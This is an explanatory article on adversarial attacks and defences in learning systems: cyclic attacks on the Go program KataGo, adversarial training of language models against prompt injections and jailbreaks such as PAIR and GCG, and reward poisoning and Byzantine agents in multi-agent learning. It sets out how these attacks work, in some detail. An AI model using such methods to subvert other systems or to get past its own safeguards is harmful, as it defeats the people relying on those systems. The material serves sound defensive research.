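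Each victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the final adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games against the ninth-round victim at 65,536 visits, even though it had practised only against victims using up to 512 visits.

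That adversary had come out of the same sequence of rounds, so the researchers also trained attackers that had never met the intermediate victims. One started from the early snapshot and, with under 5% of the ninth-round victim's compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. This attacker leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and the victim could save itself by taking almost any of them. Instead, the victim reinforces a ring of its own stones that is about to be captured. With more search the victim mostly avoided this mistake, and the attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A second outside attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network, so the nine rounds did give some protection.

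They also cost some skill. The undefended network beats the ninth-round victim in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, although both remain superhuman.

Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used for the nine rounds of defence. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues stopped several adversaries early, and those from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims. The next victim in each case therefore trained against a weak opponent, and the researchers doubt that it learned much from this. It is hard to tell from this experiment what nine rounds with more compute would achieve.

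The "under 5%" figure also depends on what counts as the victim's compute. Of the 28,296 GPU-days in total, 21,681 went into KataGo's ordinary training before anyone tried to defend it. The attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about 21% of the remainder, which includes the compute for the adversaries used in training. But an attacker who already had the older cyclic adversary could break the May 2024 network with 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of that network's training compute.

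### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, one that fails for large groups. A ring is likely to expose this failure because no small patch shows that it closes on itself. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it should not have the weakness if convolutions are the cause.

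Nobody had trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. The program plays at about the level of a top human professional with 32,768 visits, and a version with 65,536 won two of three games against professionals. A fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits with no further training.

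The researchers also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that is winning for black. With 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. Distance can hardly be the problem on such a small board, so the program seems to misjudge rings themselves. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

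The table below shows the main results for all three defences. The last column gives the attacker's total compute, including that of any adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
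| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth-round victim | Last adversary in the sequence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round victim | Last adversary in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
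| Ninth-round victim | First outside attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Ninth-round victim | Second outside attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row replaces the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave for the same attack, because the newer paper estimates KataGo's training compute differently.

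### Three meanings of robustness

Whether a defence worked depends on how robustness is defined. In image recognition, researchers often call a classifier robust if its answer stays the same after any small change to the picture. Go has no obvious counterpart, so Tseng and colleagues give three definitions of robustness.

A system is human-robust if it never fails where an ordinary skilled person would have succeeded. It fails this test if an all-knowing observer could pause the game at some point and hand the next decisions to such a person, who has no hindsight but would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. All the defended programs fail. An amateur facing a cyclic attack can capture the small group inside the ring.

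Training-compute robustness is the price of a successful attack. For a victim π, it is the least compute that any training scheme τ needs to produce an adversary π_τ that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games, without using more compute per move than the victim does:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\tau}\ \{\, \text{compute}(\tau) \;:\; \Pr[\pi_\tau \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1 - p \,\}$$

As with exploitability, an experiment can only bound the compute an attack needs, in this case from above, because an attack that needs less may exist. An attacker who repeats the victim's whole training run gets an equal player, which wins half the games, so winning half the games never requires more compute than the victim's training did. The 467% in the last row of the table is therefore not evidence that beating the transformer takes a lot of compute. Its adversary inherited most of its training from the original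 attack on KataGo, and the fine-tuning alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a victim's win rate against an adversary improves as the victim searches more. The baseline is the victim's improvement against a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. A victim fails the test if it needs more search to beat an unskilled adversary than to beat that copy. None of the defended programs passes against the strongest cyclic adversaries. The ninth-round victim does reasonably well against the two outside attackers, although it fails the other two tests against them.

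An owner should decide which of these is important before paying for a defence. The third may be enough for a warehouse operator whose robots can pause for a second in an odd situation. The first matters more if a supervisor can't step in.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likeliest source of the weakness. A program that trains against itself rarely meets an opponent that exploits its blind spots, so nothing corrects them. They infer this mostly by ruling out other causes. The cyclic attack works on several Go programs from different developers, and switching the network to a transformer did not remove the weakness, which appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program got stronger. But they did not train a program by any other method for comparison. They name some alternatives to self-play, such as keeping a varied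 population of opponents, and leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally.

Self-play can also be only part of the explanation. It accounts for how the flaw arose, but the defended programs then trained on many games in which rings decided the result. A person who learns to beat one cyclic attack can beat nearly all of them. The programs seem to have learned each version mostly separately, so changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was enough to beat them again. There are so many possible versions that adding examples one at a time covers them very slowly.

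There is some evidence that the defences reduced the number of ways to beat the system. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left fewer shapes that worked.

The same pattern appears in other parts of machine learning. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, researchers then devised multi-step attacks, and a later defence against those was also broken.

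### KataGo since 2024

These win rates are for older networks. KataGo's site announced a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April. In summer 2026 the project released a transformer-based design, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. There appears to be no published test of any of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The 2024 transformer's results are a poor guide to how they would perform, because it had little more than 1% of the May 2024 network's training and none of its hand-written positions.

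The closest newer result is *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), which mixes convolutional and transformer blocks in one network and reports better play and better handling of circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues, citing an earlier paper on the same design, describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions. Testing a network on recorded positions is also a weaker test than playing it against a new opponent that is free to look for others.

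### Language models trained against an attacker

More recent experiments apply the same loop to language models, with somewhat better results. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model writes prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a defender model reads while doing a task. The attacker gets no reward for invalid attacks. As the two trained together, the defender's resistance to a separate set of injections rose almost steadily. The attackers, however, tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks. This looks like the problem in Go, where an adversary with one working ring had little reason to look for another. Training each attacker against several defenders at once made its attacks more varied.

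*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a harder test, in which established attack methods search for new prompts that make the finished model comply with harmful requests. An attack called PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original model and 7.2% after joint training. The success rate of another attack, GCG, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training had concentrated on readable prompts, which may be why it helped less against GCG. These are large reductions, but the attack methods were all known in advance, and Go programs also looked safe against known attacks.

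### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining is easiest to justify when the attack will stay the same, because defending against a fixed attack took little compute in every Go experiment. Many troublesome agents keep behaving the same way, including faulty robots and hostile ones whose owners never update them.

Even then the victim may lose some ordinary performance. Suppose the warehouse robot that makes 95 deliveries an hour normally, and 60 against its adversary, makes 92 and 80 after retraining. It gains 20 deliveries in every hour when the adversary is present and loses 3 in every other hour. If q is the share of hours with the adversary, retraining pays when

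$$20q > 3(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > 3/23 \approx 13\%$$

But if the adversary's operator can train a new attack overnight that cuts deliveries back to 60, the gain lasts one shift, while the loss of 3 in quiet hours remains until someone retrains the victim again.

Against an attacker that adapts, retraining mainly delays the next successful attack and makes it take more computing. This can be enough if the computing costs more than the attacker stands to gain, but 293 GPU-days is only about three days on a hundred GPUs. An owner who retrains should probably spend most of the money on finding varied attacks, since those were the bottleneck in Go. It also makes sense to keep at least one adversary out of the training, and the final version needs a fresh search for attacks like any other update, because the victim's results against adversaries it trained on are very little help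 in predicting how it will do against a new one.

If the attacker can always move last, the money may be better spent on a different kind of defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections until they get past whatever defence is in place, makes this argument about detectors of malicious text. An owner can retrain the detector on the benchmark's attacks, but the benchmark then runs again against the new detector. The two defences that held up best in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the values that an agent passes to its tools may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

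## Protecting systems that learn from one another

Retraining also exposes the victim to poisoning, whose effects can outlast the attack. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attack on a policy that has finished training does no more harm once the attacker stops, while a poisoned learner keeps the bad policy it has learned.

### One agent that never updates

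Many groups of learners share what they know by averaging. Take three agents that each hold an estimate of the same quantity and replace it every round with the average of all three. Two honest agents start at 0. The third always reports 10 and ignores what it hears. After one round the honest agents hold (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.33, then 5.56, then 7.04. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap:

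$$x_t = 10\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t\right)$$

The two honest agents' values approach 10, reaching 9.83 after ten rounds. If the third agent had also averaged, all three would have settled at 3.33. The third agent controls the result because it refuses to update, and if it always reported 1, it would pull the others all the way to 1. Adding honest agents only slows this down. With 99 of them, each round closes 1% of the remaining gap, and they are halfway to the adversary's value after 69 rounds.

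Honest learners usually have their own data, which pull their estimates away from the adversary's value. Suppose that before each averaging round, both honest agents move a fraction s of the way back to 0, the value their data support. They then settle at 10/(1 + 2s), which is 5 for s = 0.5, 8.3 for s = 0.1 and 9.8 for s = 0.01. Many learning algorithms shrink s over time so that noisy measurements don't keep moving the estimates, but this also removes the only pull away from the adversary's value.

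### A network that learns someone else's goal

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that the same thing happens to agents learning whole policies. Each agent in their network receives a private reward, and the honest agents try to maximise the team's average. Since no agent sees the others' rewards, each keeps a critic, which predicts future reward, and a model of the team's average reward. At every step it adjusts both towards its own latest reward, sends their parameters to its neighbours, and averages the parameters it receives with its own. It uses both estimates to improve its policy. The adversary runs the same algorithm but skips the averaging.

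The proof first shows that all the parameters stay bounded. The adversary's parameters z^j then converge to the values z_θ that it would have reached by learning alone, because nothing from the other agents enters them. Meanwhile, every agent's distance from the network average z̄ shrinks to zero, because the averaging continues while the learning steps fade:

$$z^j \to z_\theta, \qquad z^i - \bar z \to 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad z^i \to z_\theta$$

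If the adversary ignores the other agents and all the agents still reach agreement, they must have adopted the adversary's value estimates. Policies change more slowly than these estimates, so by the time an honest agent's policy changes much, the agent is already evaluating its actions by the adversary's reward. The network's joint policy converges, up to approximation error, to a local maximum of the adversary's objective.

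The result rests on seven assumptions:

- Every policy gives every action some probability, and the system can get from any state to any other.
- A projection step keeps the policy parameters within a bounded region.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The averaging weights connect the network on average over time, and do not depend on the current rewards.
- The critic and the reward model are linear functions of fixed features.
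- Learning steps shrink at suitable rates, and those of the policy shrink faster.
- There is exactly one adversary, and it has a well-defined objective.

These assumptions are similar to those behind the original proof that the algorithm works among honest agents, so an owner who relies on that proof can't dismiss the attack as the result of strange conditions. The least realistic assumption for modern systems is linearity, which Figura and colleagues dropped in their experiment. They trained five agents with neural networks on a 6×6 grid, where each agent had its own target square and lost reward for being far from it and for collisions. All five reached their squares when there was no adversary, but when one agent skipped the averaging, it was the only one to reach its square.

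The adversary in this experiment earned no reward for harming the other agents. They did badly because they had learned to maximize a reward that didn't include their own targets. A robot with a broken receiver could do the same damage without malice, because it would keep sending its parameters but never receive the others'.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, 2021) proves that a resilient version of this algorithm keeps honest agents' estimates within bounds if no honest agent has more than H Byzantine neighbours and the network is well enough connected. The discussion of redundancy explains how such methods work.

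### Tampering with the reward

An adversary can attack from outside the group if it can alter the victim's rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that a shop's ranking system learns to promote the seller's product. Such a seller knows little about the market and even less about the ranking algorithm. U2, the attack Rakhsha and colleagues present, starts with no knowledge of either.

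In this setting, a series of learners take turns in the same environment. The attacker watches their states, actions and rewards, and can change each reward before the learner receives it. It tries to make the learners adopt a target policy while minimizing the size of its changes plus a penalty λ for every step on which a learner departs from the target, averaged over all steps.

An attacker that knew the environment would leave the rewards for target actions alone and lower the others just enough to make the target actions look better. For example, if a robot gets a reward of 1.0 for taking the fast aisle and 0.6 for the slow one, subtracting slightly more than 0.4 from the fast aisle's reward makes the slow aisle look better. Once the robot has settled on the slow aisle, the attacker has to change a reward only when the robot tries the fast aisle again.

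U2 has to find these numbers out, and it uses the first few victims to do so. It replaces all their rewards with coin flips, 1 or 0, whatever they do. No action then looks better than any other, so an efficient learner has to keep trying all of them to be sure it has not missed a small advantage. The attacker records the true rewards and the resulting states, and works out which environments are consistent with them. When few enough remain, it switches to penalties large enough to work in all of them. With high probability, the cost per step is at most

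$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,c \;+\; \left(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty + \lambda + m\right)\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T}$$

Here L is the number of learners, T is the number of steps each one takes, and k₀ is an upper bound on the number of learners used for exploration, which grows only with log L. The factor c is the cost per step while exploring. Δ* is the smallest sufficient penalty, and m is the extra penalty the attacker accepts because it doesn't know the environment exactly. SubOpt(T) is an upper bound on the number of poor actions a learner takes. The first term shrinks as L grows, and the second shrinks as T grows. A more efficient learner takes fewer poor actions, which lowers the cost of poisoning it.

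This theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every policy visits every state with some probability, and it assumes that the attacker can tamper with the rewards. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) doubt that the last assumption is realistic for an agent defending a computer network. The attacker would have to tamper with traffic and logs, which ordinary measures such as encryption can prevent, and an attacker strong enough to do that would be unlikely to start by fooling the learner. They consider misleading behaviour a more realistic threat.

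### Misleading a defender with harmless-looking actions

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) describes an experiment in which a learning agent defends a ten-node network against an attacker trying to steal valuable data. At each step, the defender picks a machine and either isolates it or moves it to another network. It sees only counts of events such as file transfers, logins and failed requests. The defender earns more reward for trapping the attacker in a decoy network than for isolating it, and loses reward for isolating a machine that is behaving normally. Against an attacker using known techniques, the best-trained defender let the attacker steal fake data from the decoy and earned an average reward close to the maximum of 1.

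The researchers then let the attacker add actions that an ordinary user might take. With the same algorithm and settings, the defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data most of the time without altering any logs or rewards.

They call this poisoning, but an attacker that behaves like a user may simply be harder to recognise from event counts, in which case nothing went wrong with the learning. A tester could check by taking the defender trained against the deceptive attacker and running it against the original attacker. If it also fails there, the training damaged it. If the defender merely can't tell attackers from users, it needs better observations, and cleaner training data won't help much.

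### Misleading a group from its centre

In social learning, agents try to determine which of several hypotheses is true by combining their own noisy observations with their neighbours' beliefs. *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) studies the case of two hypotheses. Each agent first updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using a likelihood function that gives the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. It then takes a weighted geometric average of its own updated belief and its neighbours'.

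The attackers don't know which hypothesis is true. They follow the whole procedure, including the averaging, but with a false likelihood function, so evidence for one hypothesis counts as evidence for the other. This makes them much harder to spot than an agent that always reports 10.

Whether they succeed depends partly on each agent's centrality u, a measure of how far its belief eventually influences the network's. The centralities of all agents add up to 1. Write θ* for the true hypothesis, θ for the false one, L for an honest likelihood function and L̂ for a false one. The whole network converges to the false hypothesis if

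$$\sum_{\text{honest } k} u_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{L_k(\zeta \mid \theta^*)}{L_k(\zeta \mid \theta)}\right] \;<\; \sum_{\text{malicious } k} u_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\hat L_k(\zeta \mid \theta)}{\hat L_k(\zeta \mid \theta^*)}\right]$$

The left side is the average evidence that the honest agents contribute for the truth per round, weighted by their influence. The right side is the attackers' evidence for the falsehood. If the left side is larger, all agents, including the attackers, converge to the truth.

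The researchers simulated 11 honest and 4 malicious agents whose observations pointed to the truth with probability p. An attacker's false likelihoods could be as extreme as 0.001 and 0.999. Putting these numbers into the condition gives the share of total influence that the attackers need:

| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the attackers need | 17% | 30% |
| Influence of four agents with average connections | 27% | 27% |
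| Influence of four agents, one at the centre of a star | 49% | 49% |
| Influence of four agents, all at the edge of a star | 19% | 19% |

This agrees with simulations by Ntemos and colleagues. With p = 0.8, the attackers misled both a randomly connected network and a star-shaped one with a malicious centre. With p = 0.95, the random network converged to the truth, but the star was still misled. They did not simulate a star with an honest centre, but by the same condition it would resist four attackers at p = 0.95. An owner who can't improve the agents' sensors may still be able to choose which agent is at the centre.

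The attackers need so little influence because each of their observations counts for so much. If no agent could claim stronger evidence than an honest one, they would need more than half of the total influence. But even one attacker with informative observations can always succeed if it knows enough about the honest network and nothing limits how extreme its false likelihoods are. Such a limit is hard to enforce because agents see only their neighbours' processed beliefs and never the raw data behind them, as Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues note in *Deception in Social Learning* (2021).

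### Blocking agents that give bad tips

An agent can judge another agent's advice more easily when it can test it. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average payoffs, and its regret (the shortfall from the best choice) adds up over the rounds. Suppose n honest agents face the same options. Each explores a small share of them and occasionally asks another agent which one pays best. A good tip eventually spreads to everyone, and each agent's regret over T rounds is around (K/n) log(T)/Δ, compared with around K log(T)/Δ for an agent working alone, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the others.

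*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) proves that a single malicious agent recommending options at random eliminates this advantage, however many honest agents there are. Each bad recommendation makes the recipient test another option, until it has tested all K.

Their remedy is to block agents whose tips fail. After receiving a tip, an honest agent plays for a while and checks whether the recommended option became the one it used most. If not, it ignores the sender for a period that grows with time. A bad tip at round t blocks the sender until about round t². So a tip that fails at round 10 costs its sender 90 rounds of silence. If the sender gives another bad tip at round 100, the block lasts until round 10,000, and the next one lasts until round 100 million. (The general rule works in communication phases and blocks from phase j to phase j^η, with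 η > 1.)

Blocks are temporary because honest agents also give bad tips early on, when they have little data. A blocked honest agent may be the only one exploring the best option, and the others need to hear from it later. Vial and colleagues show that the early blocks are short enough for the best option to reach every honest agent in a time that doesn't depend on T. From then until round T^(1/K), malicious agents can still make honest agents run many useless tests, but this period is too short to add much regret. After that round, each malicious agent can place only about log₂ K more bad tips, or about seven when K = 100.

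With m malicious agents, regret grows as

$$\min\left\{m + \frac{K}{n},\; K\right\}\frac{\log T}{\Delta}$$

Collaboration therefore beats learning alone when m < K(1 − 1/n). With K = 100 options and n = 25 honest agents, that allows up to m = 95 malicious agents. However, this condition compares growth rates and ignores constant factors. When the full bound's constants are included, for η = 2 and equal gaps, the guaranteed advantage disappears above 29 malicious agents. The full bound also contains a term that does not grow with T, and this term exceeds 10³⁹ with the settings of the paper's own experiments. An agent can lose at most 1 per round, so for a run of any practical length the bound is far above the largest possible loss and guarantees nothing useful.

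The experiments are better evidence for practical use. With 25 honest agents, 10 malicious ones and 100 options, blocking cut the method's regret by more than half. Regret was then closer to that of agents told in advance whom to ignore than to that of agents learning alone. A test with film ratings and 15 malicious agents gave similar results. An attacker can still give good tips for a long time and then switch to bad ones, and the researchers suspect that every method will suffer some loss from each agent that does this.

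### Sharing measurements instead of tips

*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025; AAAI 2026) studies agents that send their neighbours actual reward totals. It considers two kinds of attacker. One corrupts the rewards that agents observe, up to a total budget C. The other controls Byzantine agents, whose budget is effectively unlimited.

The DeMABAR algorithm discards the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest, which is a form of redundancy. Each agent also keeps sampling every option occasionally, so the number of extra choices caused by one corrupted period roughly halves in each later period. If corruption reaches more neighbours than the filter can handle, regret rises in proportion to the attacker's budget, C. An attacker with a small budget therefore does limited damage even if it reaches every agent.

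For Byzantine agents, the owner must set a limit α, below one half, on the share of any honest agent's neighbours that may be hostile. The main term of the regret bound is then

$$\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\sum_{\Delta_k>0}\frac{\ln^2 T}{v\,\Delta_k}$$

where v is roughly the number of agents in a neighbourhood and Δ_k is how much worse option k is than the best. Sharing among v agents divides the regret by v, and allowing for hostile ones gives some of that back. With α = 0.4, twenty agents help about as much as four honest ones would.

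But the bound contains ln² T, while the bound for an agent learning alone contains ln T. Ignoring constants, sharing is guaranteed to help only when v(1 − 2α) exceeds ln T. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so the neighbourhood must contain more than 17 agents if a tenth may be hostile, and more than 69 if 40% may be. An earlier method by Zhu and colleagues avoids the extra logarithm, but it improves on learning alone by only a constant factor. Its agents also send messages every round, whereas DeMABAR's communication grows only with ln T.

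The limit α applies to each neighbourhood, not to the whole network, so an attacker with few agents can exceed it by placing all of them around one victim.

### What the training curves show

An owner usually judges training by a curve of reward over time, and several of these attacks leave that curve looking healthy.

| Attack | What the owner sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent skips the averaging | The estimated team reward levels off, only later than usual | True reward for each agent: high for the adversary, low for the rest |
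| Reward poisoning, coin-flip phase | Reward stays near one half, whatever the learner does | The true rewards, if someone records them separately |
| Reward poisoning, penalty phase | Reward climbs and levels off normally | Separate records for the actions the learner gave up |
| Harmless-looking actions | The defender's reward stays low | A run with the same settings against an ordinary attacker |
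| False evidence in social learning | Beliefs approach certainty and all agents agree | Test cases with known answers |
| Malicious tips | Reward improves no faster than for an agent alone | A record of how each sender's tips turned out |

The penalty phase of reward poisoning may be the hardest to catch. The attacker leaves rewards for target actions unchanged, and a trained victim mostly takes those actions, so an auditor who checks its recent rewards will find nearly all of them genuine. Most of the false rewards are in older records, from when the victim was still trying other actions.

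A poor learning curve doesn't prove an attack. In the network-defence experiments, one learning algorithm with a badly chosen learning rate also failed against the ordinary attacker. Performance that improves and then worsens late in learning is more suspicious. In the work of Vial and colleagues, malicious agents kept recommending the bad options that each victim had tried least. Agents that didn't use blocking discarded the best option after about 60,000 rounds, and their regret started climbing again.

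Even a perfect reward curve can't show whether a team is secure. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical records under the same attack on a team, so more data of the same kind would not help the owner tell them apart. In at least one of them, the learner's regret measured by reward is exactly zero while its regret measured by security grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

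### When to stop the victim learning

Freezing the victim so that it no longer learns stops poisoning at once, but gives an attacker a fixed target for the kind of search for weaknesses that beat the Go program KataGo. Freezing is the better choice when the task changes slowly, much of what the victim learns comes from agents its owner doesn't control, and the owner can't check those lessons independently. It suits a warehouse robot with a settled floor plan, but usually not a trading program or a network defender, because a fixed policy soon goes out of date in those settings.

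The owner can often freeze only part of the victim. Bandit agents can ignore all tips and keep learning from their own rewards, which loses the benefit of collaboration but limits their regret to that of learning alone. The agents in the averaging example could likewise ignore the other agents and go back to using their own data. An owner can also collect experience continuously but test each new version of the policy before deploying it, so that poisoned experience can affect deliveries only if the new version passes.

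Freezing a system does not undo what it has already learned. An owner who suspects poisoning should restore a version saved before the adversary arrived. This requires keeping old versions for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. With a slow attack like the averaging one, there is no obvious date to go back to, because each round changes the victim only slightly.

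## Preparing a cooperating team for a hostile member

Freezing a team stops poisoning, but the team can still fail if one member turns against it. An attacker may take over one robot in a fleet, or a fault may make it behave harmfully. The rest of the team can then lose much more than that one member's work.

### Why trained teamwork is fragile

Researchers usually train cooperating agents on a shared reward. The agents can use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each acts on its own partial view. It has to guess what teammates out of sight are doing from how they behaved in training. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that this makes such teams highly vulnerable when one member departs from its policy.

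Suppose two warehouse robots have to lift a heavy pallet together. If one robot's partner came every time in training, driving to the pallet and waiting was always the right choice, so that robot never needed to learn when to give up.

The training method can make this worse. In QMIX, a widely used method, a central network combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) points out that this network is trained on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so its estimates become unreliable when an agent doesn't.

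### Training one member against the rest

The attack uses the same trick as the search against a frozen opponent. The tester freezes every member except one and trains the remaining member i to make the team's reward as low as possible:

$$\min_{\hat\pi^i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R\big(s_t, \hat a^i_t, a^{-i}_t\big)\right]$$

Here R is the team's reward, â^i is the hostile member's action, and a^{-i} stands for the actions of the frozen teammates.

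Lin and colleagues ran an early version of this attack on a StarCraft II team trained with QMIX. They trained a policy to find the most damaging action for one member, then altered what that member observed until its own network chose that action. On average, the alterations added up to 8.3 across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

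The fall in win rate is weak evidence of how clever the attack was, because the team apparently won only 3.4% of its games even when one member simply acted at random. Later, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that neither QMIX nor MAPPO, another standard method for training teams, withstood attacks on agents' actions.

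A hostile member can also use its teammates' expectations against them. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) describes a StarCraft battle in which the hostile unit simply moves forward. Two damaged teammates retreat to draw the enemy after them, as if help were coming. This leaves a third, badly damaged unit exposed, and the enemy destroys it.

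### A game with hidden types

Li and colleagues propose a defence in which each agent keeps a belief about which teammate, if any, is hostile, and acts on that belief. They describe the problem as a Bayesian game, in which every player has a private type and the others know only how probable each type is.

At the start of an episode, each agent i receives a type θ^i, which is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if it is hostile. At most one agent is hostile, and types do not change during the episode. An honest agent follows its trained policy π^i. If the agent is hostile, an adversary's policy π̂^i chooses its actions. Each agent knows only its own history H^i of observations and actions, from which it forms the belief

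$$b^i_t = p(\theta \mid H^i_t)$$

The solution is an equilibrium with two requirements. Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the honest agents' policies earn the highest expected team reward under those beliefs, assuming that any hostile member does its worst:

$$\pi_* \in \arg\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid H,b)}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi(\cdot\mid H,\theta)} V_\theta(s)\right]$$

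V_θ(s) is the team's expected future reward from state s when the types are θ. In equilibrium, no honest agent can improve the result by changing its policy, and the adversary can't make it worse by changing its own.

Earlier methods averaged over a fixed prior p(θ) about which members are hostile, instead of a belief p(θ | H) updated on the history H of the team's interactions. The team therefore had to settle on one compromise between trusting and distrusting everybody. Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, a team that acts on updated beliefs does at least as well as one that uses the fixed prior, because its beliefs converge to the truth. But real tasks end, and if a hostile member behaves honestly until the decisive moment, its teammates have no evidence against it before then.

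### One belief update with numbers

In training, Li and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that nobody was hostile and divided the other 50% equally among the members. In a team of four robots, for example, each would have a 12.5% chance of being hostile. Robot A knows that it isn't hostile, so from its perspective the probability is 4/7 that nobody is hostile and 1/7 for each of B, C and D.

A now calls B to help lift a pallet, and B does not come. Suppose an honest robot misses 10% of calls because of traffic or a low battery, and a hostile one misses 60%. Bayes' rule gives

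$$p(B \text{ hostile} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{\frac{1}{7}\times 0.6}{\frac{1}{7}\times 0.6 + \frac{6}{7}\times 0.1} = 0.5$$

| Who is hostile | Belief at the start | Chance that B misses a call | Belief after one miss | Belief after two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| B | 14% | 60% | 50% | 86% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| D | 14% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

A must then decide whether to call B again. Suppose A earns 10 points if they lift a pallet, loses 5 if it waits in vain, and can always earn 3 by carrying light parcels alone. After one miss, B will come to the next call with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, so calling earns 6.5 − 1.75 = 4.75 points on average, and A should try again. After two misses, the probability falls to 0.47 and calling earns about 2.1 points on average, so A should carry parcels.

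The result depends heavily on the prior. If A had started with a 1% chance that B was hostile, A would give up only after four misses. An honest robot misses two calls in a row once in 100 times, but four in a row only once in 10,000, so A would abandon an honest partner much less often. However, a hostile robot could waste A's time for longer.

A deployed agent can't do this calculation exactly, because that would require knowing how its teammates, honest or hostile, would act in each situation. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, to estimate the types from an agent's history. Training corrects the network's estimates against the true types, which are known at that stage. The agent's policy takes the estimate as an extra input. The adversary trains at the same time and gets more updates than the team, so that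 the team always faces a strong attack.

The researchers tested the method on a two-player coordination game, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four units, one of them hostile, fought three enemies. After training each team, they fixed its behaviour and trained a new adversary for each member in turn. In all three environments, the defended team scored close to the maximum possible under attack, and about as well as a team told which member was hostile. Averaged over a wider range of attacks, including random behaviour and false observations, it beat teams trained with other methods by about 6% in the first two environments and 25% in StarCraft. There, its units learned to concentrate their fire and protect damaged teammates even though one unit was hostile.

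### Adversaries with unknown aims

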